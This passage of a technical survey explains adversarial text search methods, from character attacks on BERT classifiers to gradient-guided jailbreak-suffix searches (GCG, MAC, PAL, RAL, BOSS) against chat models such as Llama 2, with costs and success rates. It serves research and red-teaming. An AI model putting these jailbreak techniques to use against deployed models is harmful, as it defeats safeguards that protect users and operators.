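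Charmer avoids scoring most of these by screening the positions first. Each round works as follows:

1. Put a space into each position of the expanded text in turn, or delete the character if it is already a space, and run the model on each result.
2. Keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
3. Try every character and the placeholder in each of those positions, and keep the text with the highest loss.
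4. Stop if the label has changed or the edit budget is spent. Otherwise, screen all the positions again using the new text.

For the 100-character text, one round takes 201 + 20 × 96 = 2,121 queries, about a ninth of the full number. The reduction is larger for longer texts. The longest news item that Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked had 844 characters, so one round would take 3,609 queries instead of 162,144.

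The loss is TextGrad's margin loss with its sign reversed and without the cutoff at zero, so Charmer can rank edits that all change the label. Leaving a position as it is also counts as a candidate, so the loss never falls from one round to the next. If no candidate improves on the current text and the model is deterministic, every later round will give the same result, so a program can stop there.

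### Charmer's results

Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed up to 10 edits per text, or 20 for news items. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only one position after screening. The table shows their results on BERT classifiers, with average edit distance and average time per text on an A100 graphics processor.

| Task | Charmer: success | Edits | Seconds | Charmer-Fast: success | Edits | Seconds |
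|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
| MNLI | 100% | 1.14 | 1.45 | 100% | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| RTE | 97.0% | 1.55 | 2.50 | 89.6% | 1.36 | 0.29 |
| QNLI | 97.7% | 1.94 | 9.19 | 94.7% | 2.21 | 1.33 |
| News topics (AG News) | 98.5% | 3.68 | 8.74 | 95.9% | 4.85 | 3.12 |

On RTE, the fast version appears to need fewer edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that this is because it fails on the harder texts, which need more edits.

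A single edit changed the label of 64% of the film reviews. In a separate test with one edit, the success rate rose with the number of positions kept but levelled off after about 20. Choosing the positions at random did much worse. The screening added only about a quarter of a second per text.

TextFooler and TextGrad succeeded on 95.2% and 94.0% of the same film reviews, with average edit distances of 17.2 and 21.6. Both attacks replace whole words, so the comparison reflects the permitted edits more than the search methods. An earlier character attack by Pruthi and colleagues allows a closer comparison. It never edits the same word twice, leaves the first and last letters of each word alone, skips words of fewer than four letters and uses only lowercase letters. Under these limits, Charmer succeeded on 96.7% of film reviews and the earlier attack on 90.9%. The earlier attack was still more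 restricted, because it replaced letters only with their neighbours on the keyboard.

These limits matter even more when the model has a defence against typing errors. With one such defence, Charmer succeeded on 0.96% of texts under all the limits and on 98.09% when it could use characters other than lowercase letters. The 0.96% figure therefore shows robustness only to a narrow set of edits.

For the language model Llama 2-Chat 7B, Abad Rocamora and colleagues added another round of screening to save time. They masked each token to find the most important ones, then screened only the character positions inside those. Charmer-Fast succeeded on 95.5% of film reviews, 97.1% of RTE texts and 93.5% of QNLI texts. The QNLI figure is slightly below the 95% the paper claims. They also tried projected gradient methods on character edits, which they report performed worse than Charmer.

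Even a one-letter edit can reverse the meaning of a text, as when "not funny" becomes "now funny". Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a sentence encoder to compare edited film reviews with the originals and found an average similarity of 0.90, but a tester should still read a sample of the edited texts.

### When greedy search comes close to the best edit

No known algorithm finds the best combination of edits quickly for every classifier. Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for some simple convex classifiers. They show that a fast general algorithm would also solve subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

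Under further assumptions, however, greedy search has a guarantee. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wanted label that the tester can reach by editing only the positions in a set $S$. This function is monotone, meaning that adding a position to $S$ never lowers it, because the tester can leave the new position unchanged. It is submodular if gains diminish, so that a position adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. For any sets $X \subseteq Y$ and any position $i$ outside $Y$,

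$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y)$$

If both conditions hold, then the set $G$ that greedy search chooses in $k$ rounds satisfies

$$f(G) - f(\emptyset) \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\big)^k\Big)\big(f(S^*) - f(\emptyset)\big)$$

where $S^*$ is the best set of $k$ positions and $\emptyset$ is the empty set, which stands for the unedited text. The factor is 75% for two edits and 67% for five. As $k$ grows, it falls towards $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, which is the figure Lei and colleagues give.

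The proof tracks the gap between the current score and the best possible one. Adding all $k$ positions of $S^*$ to the current set would close the gap. Because gains diminish as the set grows, the separate gains of these positions add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one position closes at least $1/k$ of it. Greedy search picks a position that is at least as good, so each round leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and $k$ rounds leave at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap.

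This guarantee applies only to the score, so the attack may still fail. Suppose the review starts at 18% negative and the best two edits would add 40 points, taking it to 58%. Greedy search is guaranteed to gain at least 30 points, but a gain of exactly 30 would take the review to 48% and leave its label unchanged.

The theorem also assumes a more thorough search than most programs carry out. To compute $f$ for two positions, the search has to try every combination of their substitutes, but most greedy programs keep the first substitute fixed while they look for the second. Computing $f$ exactly would raise the number of queries in the second round on the review from 190 to 1,900.

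### What the guarantee assumes about the network

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified kinds of network. One is a convolutional network that reads words. Each of its filters computes a response to every short window of words, and the network passes on only the filter's strongest response. The proof needs four conditions:

- The windows do not overlap.
- The weights that combine the filters' responses into the final score are not negative.
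- The score comes from a network without dropout or the final softmax.
- No permitted substitution lowers the response of any filter.

Under these conditions, the gains from additional edits diminish because only the strongest window counts. If one edit raises a filter's response from 0.2 to 0.5 and another raises it to 0.6, making both edits still gives 0.6.

The other network is recurrent, meaning it reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state. The proof requires this state to be a single number, with positive weights on the state and the output. The activation function, which computes each new state, must never decrease, and its slope must never increase. The common ReLU function fails the slope condition because its slope rises from 0 to 1 at zero.

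Networks in practical use are much more complicated. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments had 512 hidden units instead of one. Neither theorem applies to transformers such as BERT. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, but they leave this for future work. For these models, the guarantee can explain why greedy search might work well, but a tester cannot use it to put a limit on what the search has missed.

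### How greedy search fails

Suppose a tester may edit two of three positions, A, B and C, with the following gains.

| Edited positions | Gain |
|---|---|
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.35 |
| A and C | 0.35 |
| B and C | 0.60 |

Greedy search edits A first because it has the largest gain. Editing either of the other positions then adds 0.05, so the search ends at 0.35. The best pair, B and C, gains 0.60, so greedy search reaches only 58% of the best value, less than the 75% that the theorem would guarantee for two edits.

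The theorem does not apply because submodularity requires that an edit's gain never grow as other edits are made, and editing C adds 0.20 alone but 0.40 after B. Re-scoring does not help because the search has already edited A by the time it scores any pairs.

Gains like these can arise when two words independently support a classifier's answer. Suppose a filter in a convolutional network detects praise and responds with 0.9 to "perfect" and 0.8 to "moving". Each word has a substitute that lowers its response to 0.3, and no other word scores above 0.3. Editing "perfect" alone lowers the strongest response by only 0.1, because "moving" still gives 0.8. Editing "moving" alone changes nothing. Editing both lowers the strongest response by 0.6. Lei and colleagues therefore have to exclude substitutions that lower a filter's response, even though attacking a positive review will often require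 them.

A beam of two would find the best pair in the three-position example. It keeps A and either B or C after the first round, and the second round reaches B and C together. On the 20-word review, this would take 200 + 2 × 190 = 580 queries instead of 390. But if A had two substitutes with gains above 0.20, they would fill the beam, and the search would again end at 0.35 unless it limited how many texts in the beam could edit the same position.

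## Greedy search guided by gradients

Scoring every candidate exactly takes too many queries when the replacement can be any token in the vocabulary. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 possible single-token swaps, and choosing one edit would take a query for each. A tester with white-box access can estimate the effect of all these swaps from a single gradient.

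### HotFlip's estimate

HotFlip is the attack that changed "mood" to "mooP". Its estimate treats the loss as a straight line near the current text. If $x$ is the current text in one-hot form and $x'$ is the text after an edit, then

$$L(x') - L(x) \approx \nabla L(x) \cdot (x' - x)$$

Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ at position $i$ changes only two entries of the one-hot vector. The entry for $a$ goes from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ goes from 0 to 1, so the right-hand side becomes

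$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Suppose the gradient at the last letter of "mood" has entries of 0.3 for "d", 1.9 for "P" and 0.8 for "q". Subtracting the entry for "d" gives an estimated increase in loss of 1.6 for changing the letter to "P" and 0.5 for changing it to "q".

The current token's entry is the same for all candidates at a given position, so it does not affect their order, but it does matter when comparing swaps at different positions. Suppose a tester wants to lower the loss. At one position the current token has an entry of −2.0 and the best candidate has −2.5, and at another they have 1.0 and −1.0. The first candidate has the lower entry, but the second swap is estimated to lower the loss by 2.0, compared with 0.5 for the first.

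HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of swaps, because each later letter of the word moves one place. Putting an "s" in front of "mood" changes four places, counting the blank at the end. Ebrahimi and colleagues add up the estimates for these swaps and divide by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of swaps, so that long shifts do not score higher just because they involve more swaps.

To find several edits, the attack uses a beam search that keeps 10 texts and can change up to 10% of the characters. For a 280-character news item, this takes at most 280 forward and 280 backward passes, about as much compute as 840 queries. Exact scoring with an alphabet of 69 symbols would take about 5.4 million queries. The beam search made the news classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the items.

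The beam search ranks a series of edits by the sum of their estimated effects, so an error in the first estimate stays in the total. Computing the gradient for the next edit already requires a forward pass on the edited text, which gives the true loss. A program can therefore replace the earlier estimates with that loss without extra computation.

### When the estimate ranks the wrong swap first

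Suppose a tester wants a language model to write "Good morning" and may change one prompt token, currently "cup". For simplicity, let each token's embedding be a single number $e$ and the loss be $(e-1)^2$. At "cup", where $e = 0$, the slope of the loss is −2, so the estimated change in loss from swapping in another token is −2 times that token's embedding.

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True loss | True change in loss |
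|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" (current) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "mug" | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| "tea" | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| "lamp" | 3 | −6 | 4 | +3 |

The estimate ranks "lamp" first, although "lamp" is the only candidate that raises the loss. A search that relies only on the estimate would switch to "lamp", where the slope is 4. From there, the estimated changes are −12 for "cup", −10 for "mug" and −8 for "tea", so the search would go back to "cup" and repeat the same two swaps forever.

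The remedy is to use the gradient only to choose a shortlist, then run the model on the shortlisted texts. A shortlist of two contains "lamp" and "tea". Two queries give a loss of 4 for "lamp" and 0 for "tea", so the search picks "tea", the best of all the candidates. A shortlist of one would contain only "lamp", so the shortlist has to be long enough to allow for errors in the gradient's ranking.

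### From AutoPrompt to GCG

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used such a shortlist to find out what language models had learned in training. They added the same few tokens to every film review, followed by a gap, and had the model fill the gap with a word that indicated a positive or negative opinion. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one of the added tokens, uses the gradient to shortlist $k$ replacements, runs the model with each one and keeps the best.

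The search computes the gradient on one batch of training reviews and evaluates replacements on another, so a replacement that helps only on the first batch is unlikely to be chosen. Using prompts found this way, the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% using a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned AutoPrompt into Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They changed one thing about how the search draws its candidates. AutoPrompt chooses a position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements at all positions in the same step. One step of GCG works as follows:

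1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current text, which gives one number for each token at each position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative numbers.
3. Draw $B$ candidates. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all $B$ candidates and move to the one with the lowest loss.

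The usual settings are a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. The shortlists contain 5,120 swaps (20 × 256), and each step tests about a tenth of them.

Testing swaps at all positions helps when only a few positions can be improved. Suppose only two of the 20 positions have useful swaps, and each has 10 useful swaps on its shortlist. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it chooses one of these two in only 10% of steps. GCG's 512 draws include at least one of the 20 useful swaps in about 87% of steps.

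Zou and colleagues compared GCG and AutoPrompt on 100 exact target strings, giving both a shortlist of 256 tokens and 512 candidates per step. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna 7B and 57% with Llama 2 7B Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. The gap was smaller when any answer that complied with a request counted as a success. GCG then reached 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama, and AutoPrompt reached 95% and 45%.

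The comparison may overstate the benefit of choosing among positions. A single position with a shortlist of 256 tokens has only 256 candidates. If AutoPrompt drew 512 times, at least half the draws were repeats, whereas nearly all of GCG's draws would be different texts. A longer shortlist for AutoPrompt would have made the comparison fairer.

Implementations also differ in what they do when no candidate improves the loss. The published GCG algorithm moves to the best of the new candidates even if it is worse than the current text. This can free the search from a poor solution, but the tester must then store the best text found so far. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes an AutoPrompt implementation that picks positions at random and ignores candidates that do not improve the loss.

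### What a GCG run costs

At the usual settings, GCG computes 500 gradients and evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates. If each gradient counts as three forward passes, the run takes as much compute as 257,500 forward passes. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, this is about 4 × 10^17 FLOPs.

The gradients account for only 0.6% of that total, so reducing the compute they use would barely lower it. If the search tested every swap instead of using gradients, a single step with 600,000 swaps would take more than twice as much compute as the whole GCG run.

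*GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses GCG to work out what input produced a given model output. It uses 700 steps with 700 candidates each, and reports that this takes about 490,700 forward passes. When one suffix has to work on several prompts, the model must run each candidate on every prompt. With 20 prompts and 512 candidates, each step takes 10,240 forward passes.

For very short prompts, exact scoring can be the better choice. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) builds a prompt by repeatedly adding the best token in the vocabulary to the front. This always finds the best one-token prompt, and it generally did better than GCG for prompts of up to three tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a three-token prompt would take 90,000 queries, while the GCG runs in the comparison used 34 steps of 768 candidates, or about 26,000 queries. Some of the exact method's advantage may therefore come from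 using more queries.

### MAC: keeping earlier gradients

GCG discards its gradient after every step, although the new text differs from the old one in only a single token. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average instead. Their method, Momentum Accelerated GCG (MAC), draws up its shortlists from

$$g \leftarrow \mu\, g + (1-\mu)\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the current step and $\mu$ sets how much weight the earlier gradients keep. With $\mu = 0$, the method is ordinary GCG. With $\mu = 0.6$, the value Zhang and Wei prefer, the current gradient has a weight of 40%, the previous one 24% and the one before that 14.4%.

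Averaging ranks tokens higher if they look useful at every step. Suppose one token's gradient entry is always −1, while another's alternates between −3 and +3. GCG would rank the second token higher at every other step. With $\mu = 0.6$, the second token's average settles into alternating between −0.75 and +0.75, so the first token, whose average settles at −1, then ranks higher at every step.

Such swings are likely when the search works through several prompts in turn, because each prompt gives a different gradient. Zhang and Wei measured larger gains in that setting. They ran MAC and GCG for 20 steps with 256 candidates each and counted an answer as a success if it contained no words from a list of refusal words. For suffixes trained on 20 prompts and tested on 100, the average success rate on Vicuna rose from 38.1% with GCG to 48.6% with MAC.

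That average varied widely between the five training sets, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points for GCG and 15.0 for MAC. The difference between the methods was clearer for the best suffix found during each run, at 72.7% for GCG and 86.1% for MAC. On single prompts, MAC raised the success rate on Vicuna only from 75.0% to 76.0%, which is within the variation between runs. Raising $\mu$ to 0.8 lowered the rate to 72.4%, perhaps because the averaged gradient then depended too much on old texts.

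### PAL and RAL: a substitute model, smaller batches and random candidates

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) adapts GCG to models whose gradients the tester cannot get. Its Proxy-guided Attack on LLMs computes the gradient on a proxy, a second model that is openly available. The attack draws 128 candidates from the proxy's shortlists, runs the proxy on all of them and keeps the 32 with the lowest loss. It then tries only these 32 on the model under test, and the one that does best there becomes the next text.

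PAL works well only if the proxy and target models rank candidates similarly. To improve the match, the tester can train the proxy further on the target model's answers. PAL also starts from a suffix that already works on the proxy instead of a random one.

With white-box access, PAL can use the target model itself as the proxy, as in the comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif. The filter then doesn't change the result, because the best of the 32 candidates it keeps is also the best of the original 128. This makes PAL essentially GCG with a quarter of the candidates. If the program reuses the losses from the filter, a PAL step takes as much compute as 131 forward passes, compared with 515 for a GCG step, so PAL can take nearly four steps for each step of GCG.

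Whether several steps with small batches are better than one step with a large batch depends on how common good swaps are. If 1% of the shortlisted swaps lower the loss, a batch of 512 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them, and a batch of 128 has a 72% chance. Four batches of 128 then give an average of 2.9 improving steps for the same compute as one batch of 512. Each improvement will tend to be smaller, because the best of 128 candidates is usually not as good as the best of 512. If only one swap in 10,000 helps, both approaches find an improvement about equally often for the same compute.

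The Random-search Attack on LLMs (RAL), also by Sitawarin and colleagues, needs no gradient or proxy. It replaces the gradient with a table of random numbers, so the shortlists contain random tokens, and it evaluates 32 candidates per step. With the compute of a full GCG run, it can take about 8,000 steps. In their test on Llama 2 7B, RAL succeeded on 26% of prompts within 25,000 queries. They describe GCG as succeeding about half the time with up to 256,000 queries.

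### BOSS: several short searches

MAC, PAL and RAL still follow a single text from start to finish. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, divide the steps among several searches in a method called Breadth-Oriented Suffix Search (BOSS). The searches all start from the same suffix, but they draw different random candidates and so end at different texts. BOSS works as follows:

1. Run the base search, such as GCG, 10 times for 30 steps.
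2. Choose the four most promising of the 10 resulting suffixes.
3. Continue each of the four for 50 steps.
4. Choose the final suffix from all 14 results.

The total is 10 × 30 + 4 × 50 = 500 steps, the same as a single GCG run.

Xiao and colleagues look for one suffix that works on 20 training prompts. A suffix can have a low average loss and still fail badly on one prompt, so BOSS first counts the prompts on which the loss is below a threshold. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6 on four prompts and another has 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The first has the lower average (1.0, compared with 1.05), but with a threshold of 1.5, its loss is low enough on only three prompts, while the second suffix's is low enough on all four.

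BOSS then ranks the suffixes whose coverage is close to the best. It rescales the average loss over all prompts and the average loss over the hardest half to run from 0 to 1, then combines them with weights of 0.45 and 0.20. Xiao and colleagues do not give the coverage threshold or say how close to the best a suffix has to be, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose both values.

BOSS was tested on GCG and two of its variants, I-GCG and GJO. I-GCG can change several tokens in one step and starts from suffixes that worked on easier prompts. GJO loosens the loss's requirements for the answer. The table shows average success rates over three runs on 200 test prompts with Llama 2 7B Chat. In the two middle columns, the search used BOSS's selection rule for only one of the two choices and the average loss for the other.

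| Base search | Single long run | Rule used in step 2 only | Rule used in step 4 only | Full BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

The gains also carried over to other models. Xiao and colleagues tested the suffixes on seven models not used in the search, and average success rose from 52.5% to 69.7% for GCG, from 52.7% to 69.3% for I-GCG and from 59.1% to 71.6% for GJO.

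These results do not show how much of the benefit came from running several searches and how much came from the selection rule, because no version ran several searches and used the average loss for both choices. Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 steps. More than one run generally helped, but the results often peaked at around 10 runs. Adding more runs leaves fewer steps for continuing the best suffixes.

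BOSS reportedly cut the search time from 471 to 195 minutes for GCG, from 410 to 172 for I-GCG and from 340 to 166 for GJO. This is harder to explain, because both approaches take 500 steps with 128 candidates each and so should need about the same number of forward passes. Xiao and colleagues credit the division into stages, but this does not explain why a step would take less than half as long. Running several searches in parallel could explain it, though they do not report doing so.

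They repeated the experiment with Yi 1.5 9B Chat as the target model. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 81.0% for GCG and from 23.5% to 78.5% for I-GCG, but only from 71.5% to 72.5% for GJO. The table's caption describes its standard deviations as placeholders, so readers cannot tell whether GJO's one-point gain is more than chance.

### How informative the gradient is

*ADAPT* (2026), which uses GCG to find texts that activate chosen features inside a model, describes the link between a gradient entry and the effect of a swap as an assumption. How well it holds depends on how far apart the two tokens are. All one-hot vectors are the same distance from each other, so the distance that matters is between the tokens' embeddings. With $d = e_b - e_a$ for the difference between the embeddings, $g$ for the gradient with respect to the embedding and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the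 change in loss is

$$\Delta L = g \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + \dots$$

HotFlip's estimate is the first term. The second term grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance in the same direction quadruples the error. In the "cup" example, the errors for "mug", "tea" and "lamp" are 0.25, 1 and 9, which are the squares of their distances from "cup".

The estimate also grows with distance, so of two tokens in the same favourable direction, the farther one always scores better. Shortlists therefore tend to include distant tokens, for which the estimate is least reliable.

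A small edit to the text can greatly change how a model represents it. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared how their character-level news classifier represented words before and after one-letter edits. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest neighbours of the edited word included "moral" and "coral", but "local" was not among the closest five.

Requiring substitutes to be close in meaning can keep the moves in embedding space shorter. The gradient estimate should then be more accurate than for a free suffix, where any token can replace any other. For a classifier that reads whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a substitute only if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original word's was above 0.8. They also allowed at most two changes per text and added rules on grammar and common words. Under these limits, they found adversarial edits for only 2% of the correctly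 classified film reviews.

For free suffixes, the best evidence on the gradient's value comes from comparing searches that use it differently. At equal compute, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked PAL and MAC ahead of GCG, RAL about level with GCG, and HotFlip last of 14 optimisers. HotFlip's low rank suggests that the gradient is a poor way to choose edits without checking the true loss. RAL's result does not show that the gradient is useless, because RAL also tests fewer candidates per step and so takes many more steps. Separating the two effects would require running GCG with real and random gradients at the same batch size.

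A tester can also check whether the gradient helps on the model being tested. The tester draws 100 swaps from the shortlists and 100 at random from the whole vocabulary, then runs the model on all of them. This takes 200 queries, or less than 0.1% of the compute for a GCG run. If the shortlisted swaps lower the loss neither more often nor by a larger amount than the random ones, the gradient is not helping at that point in the search. Repeating the check later in the run is useful because the gradient may be informative at the random starting text and much less so near a good solution.

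## Genetic search by mutation and crossover

A greedy search follows one text, or a few that never exchange edits. In a genetic search, crossover lets the texts exchange them.

### One generation, step by step

Take a population of four texts, each scored by the probability that the model gives to the wanted label. One generation works as follows:

1. Run the model on all four texts. Suppose they score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.
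2. Stop if any text already has the wanted label. Otherwise, copy the best text into the next generation unchanged.
3. For each of the three remaining places, draw two parents with probabilities proportional to their scores. These scores sum to 1, so the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.
4. Cross the parents by taking each word from one or the other with equal probability.
5. Mutate the child by changing one of its words.

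Producing the three children takes six draws. On average, the best text is drawn 2.4 times and the worst 0.6 times. Because the draws are independent, 30% of pairs consist of the same text twice. Crossover then returns a copy of that text, and only mutation can make the child different.

Copying the best text into the next generation keeps it from being lost by chance. There is a 5% chance that none of the six draws picks it, and even if one does, crossover can drop its edits.

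### The algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues

In the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, mutation is much more than a random change. A subroutine called Perturb carries it out:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in an embedding table and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours and discard any at a distance of more than 0.5.
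3. Put each neighbour into the sentence and keep the four that a language model rates as the best fit for the context.
4. Run the classifier on these four texts and keep the one that gives the wanted label the highest probability.

Ordinary embeddings place words from similar contexts close together, so "fast" can be a neighbour of "slow". Roth and colleagues explain that the attack avoids this by using counter-fitted embeddings. Counter-fitting adjusts the embeddings to pull synonyms together and push apart words that are merely related.

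Perturb picks a word at random, then makes a greedy choice by trying every remaining substitute for it and keeping the best. The algorithm is therefore close to a set of greedy searches that edit words in random order and exchange edits through crossover.

The search starts with 60 texts, each made by calling Perturb once on the original, and runs for up to 20 generations. Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 film reviews and 500 sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The attack could change up to 20% of the words in a review and up to 25% of the words in the second sentence of a pair.

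| Task | Search | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Genetic | 97% | 14.7% |
| Film reviews | Perturb applied greedily | 52% | 19% |
| Sentence pairs | Genetic | 70% | 23% |

Perturb alone never succeeded on the sentence pairs. The second sentences have nine words on average, so the limit usually allows only two changes.

The results on reviews do not show how much of the improvement comes from crossover and how much from extra queries. If the greedy baseline changes 20 words of a 100-word review and tests four substitutes for each, it uses 80 queries, while the genetic search can use thousands. A fairer baseline would restart the greedy search from different random words until it had used as many queries as the genetic search.

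Twenty volunteers also labelled 100 of the edited reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They rated how similar the edited reviews were to the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. That is not far below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

### Cost on the film review

Yoo and colleagues estimate the number of queries by multiplying the population, the generations and the substitutes per word. For the 20-word film review with 10 substitutes per word, this gives

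$$60 \times 20 \times 10 = 12{,}000$$

Genetic search takes about 12,000 queries, about 30 times as many as re-scoring needs for two edits. It compares better on longer texts because the number of queries it needs does not depend on the number of words. To make 20 edits in a 200-word review, re-scoring takes up to 38,100 queries, while genetic search still takes about 12,000.

Many queries on a short text are repeats. Building the starting population for the review takes 600 queries, although only 200 texts have exactly one edit. Perturb always keeps the best substitute for a word, so its 60 calls can produce at most 20 different texts, one per word. Storing the model's outputs avoids the repeated queries, but duplicate texts still take up places in the population.

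Genetic search also tends to exceed a small perturbation budget. Before mutation, a child has on average as many edits as its parents. Mutation adds one more if it picks an unchanged word, so the average rises by about one per generation. This increase is acceptable for a 100-word review with a limit of 20 edits, but with a limit of two, most children will exceed the limit from the second generation on. Alzantot and colleagues count an over-budget result as a failure. A program with a tight budget should reject such children or let mutation undo earlier edits. Otherwise, it will use most of its queries on texts that exceed the limit.

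### Population, selection pressure and mutation rate

A tester who can evaluate 1,200 texts could run 60 texts for 20 generations, 20 texts for 60 generations or 300 texts for four. A larger population keeps more edits available for crossover, while more generations allow more rounds of combining and improving them. Once near-copies fill the population, crossover has few different edits left to combine. A tester can detect this by counting the different texts in each generation.

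Selection pressure is how strongly the draw favours high scores. Drawing in proportion to the score gives almost no pressure when the scores are close. If four texts score 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34, their chances are between 23% and 27%. With a softmax of the scores, the tester can control the pressure through the temperature, as in GBDA. Morris and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 in their version of the attack. For scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this gives chances of 14%, 20%, 28% and 38%. A temperature of 0.1 gives 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, so copies of the best text would soon dominate the population.

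Softmax selection depends on the differences between scores, while proportional selection depends on their ratios. Against a very confident classifier, the first scores might be 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. Proportional selection still picks the best text 40% of the time, but a softmax with temperature 0.3 picks each text about 25% of the time, so selection is almost random until the scores spread out.

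Free characters, such as the five that Zhuang and colleagues added to a prompt, have no synonyms. A simple mutation replaces each character with a random one at a fixed probability, called the mutation rate. The table shows how different rates affect a child of five characters.

| Mutation rate | Characters changed, on average | Child unchanged | Exactly one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% | 20% |
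| 0.2 | 1 | 33% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 17% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

At a mutation rate of 0.3, the chance of no change is 0.7^5, or about 17%. A low rate wastes queries on unchanged copies, and a high rate replaces most of what the child inherited, which turns the search into random sampling.

Mutation can change two characters at once, so it can find pairs that a plain greedy search misses. At a mutation rate of 0.3, about 31% of children have exactly two changes. With 95 characters to choose from, the chance that a mutation produces one particular pair and leaves the other characters unchanged is only three or four in a million, so this method works only if many different pairs would succeed.

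### When crossover helps and when it does harm

Crossover helps most when edits work independently. In the film review, changing only "perfect" raises the probability of "negative" from 18% to 38%, and changing only "music" raises it to 32%. If one parent has the first edit and the other has the second, a quarter of their children inherit both edits, which raises the probability to 51% and changes the label.

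Genetic search can also find the pair of edits that greedy search missed in the earlier three-position example, where editing A gained 0.30, editing B or C alone gained 0.20, and editing both B and C gained 0.60. Suppose a population of 60 contains equal numbers of the three single edits and draws parents in proportion to their gain. About 16% of pairs will match B with C, and a quarter of the children from those pairs will have both edits. Among 59 children, there is a 91% chance that at least one has both, even before mutation.

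Crossover tends to separate edits that work only in combination. If one parent has both edits B and C and the other has neither, only a quarter of the children keep the pair. When two five-character strings differ in every position, only 6% of their children exactly match either parent. If each string works only as a whole, the other 94% lose the parents' effect.

Crossover can also put a child over the perturbation budget. If the limit is two changed words and each parent changes two, with none in common, 31% of their children will have three or four changes. The check that Yoo and colleagues added to crossover catches these children.

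Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CAHS-Attack*, dropped crossover because they thought it destroys a prompt's coherence. Their method searches for small edits to an image generator's prompt that move the prompt's embedding as far as possible from the original, measured by cosine similarity. Mutation keeps exactly three characters changed. It either puts a new character in an edited position or restores one edited position and changes another, so edits don't accumulate over the generations.

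A tree search then adds a three-character suffix to the best texts. On short prompts, the evolutionary stage alone lowered the similarity to 0.234, and both stages together lowered it to 0.185. Adding three fixed characters without any search lowered it to 0.212, so nearly half of the second stage's gain comes from allowing a longer edit. Xia and colleagues did not test a version with crossover, so their results do not show whether dropping it helped.

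### The improved algorithm of Wang and colleagues

Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, modified the 2018 algorithm. Their Improved Genetic Algorithm starts with one edited text for every word, which avoids the duplicates in a random starting population. According to the paper, a poor substitute stays in place in the 2018 algorithm once mutation has put it there. The improved version lets mutation change the same word again, including back to the original, up to a fixed number of times.

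The third change is one-point crossover, which cuts both parents at the same random place and joins the start of one to the end of the other. In a 20-word review, two adjacent words then come from the same parent 95% of the time, compared with 50% when crossover chooses a parent for each word separately. But the first and last words almost always come from different parents.

The table compares the two algorithms on ordinary classifiers, one convolutional (CNN) and one recurrent (LSTM). Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

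| Task and classifier | Accuracy, 2018 version | Accuracy, improved version | Words changed, 2018 version | Words changed, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, CNN | 7.1% | 0.9% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
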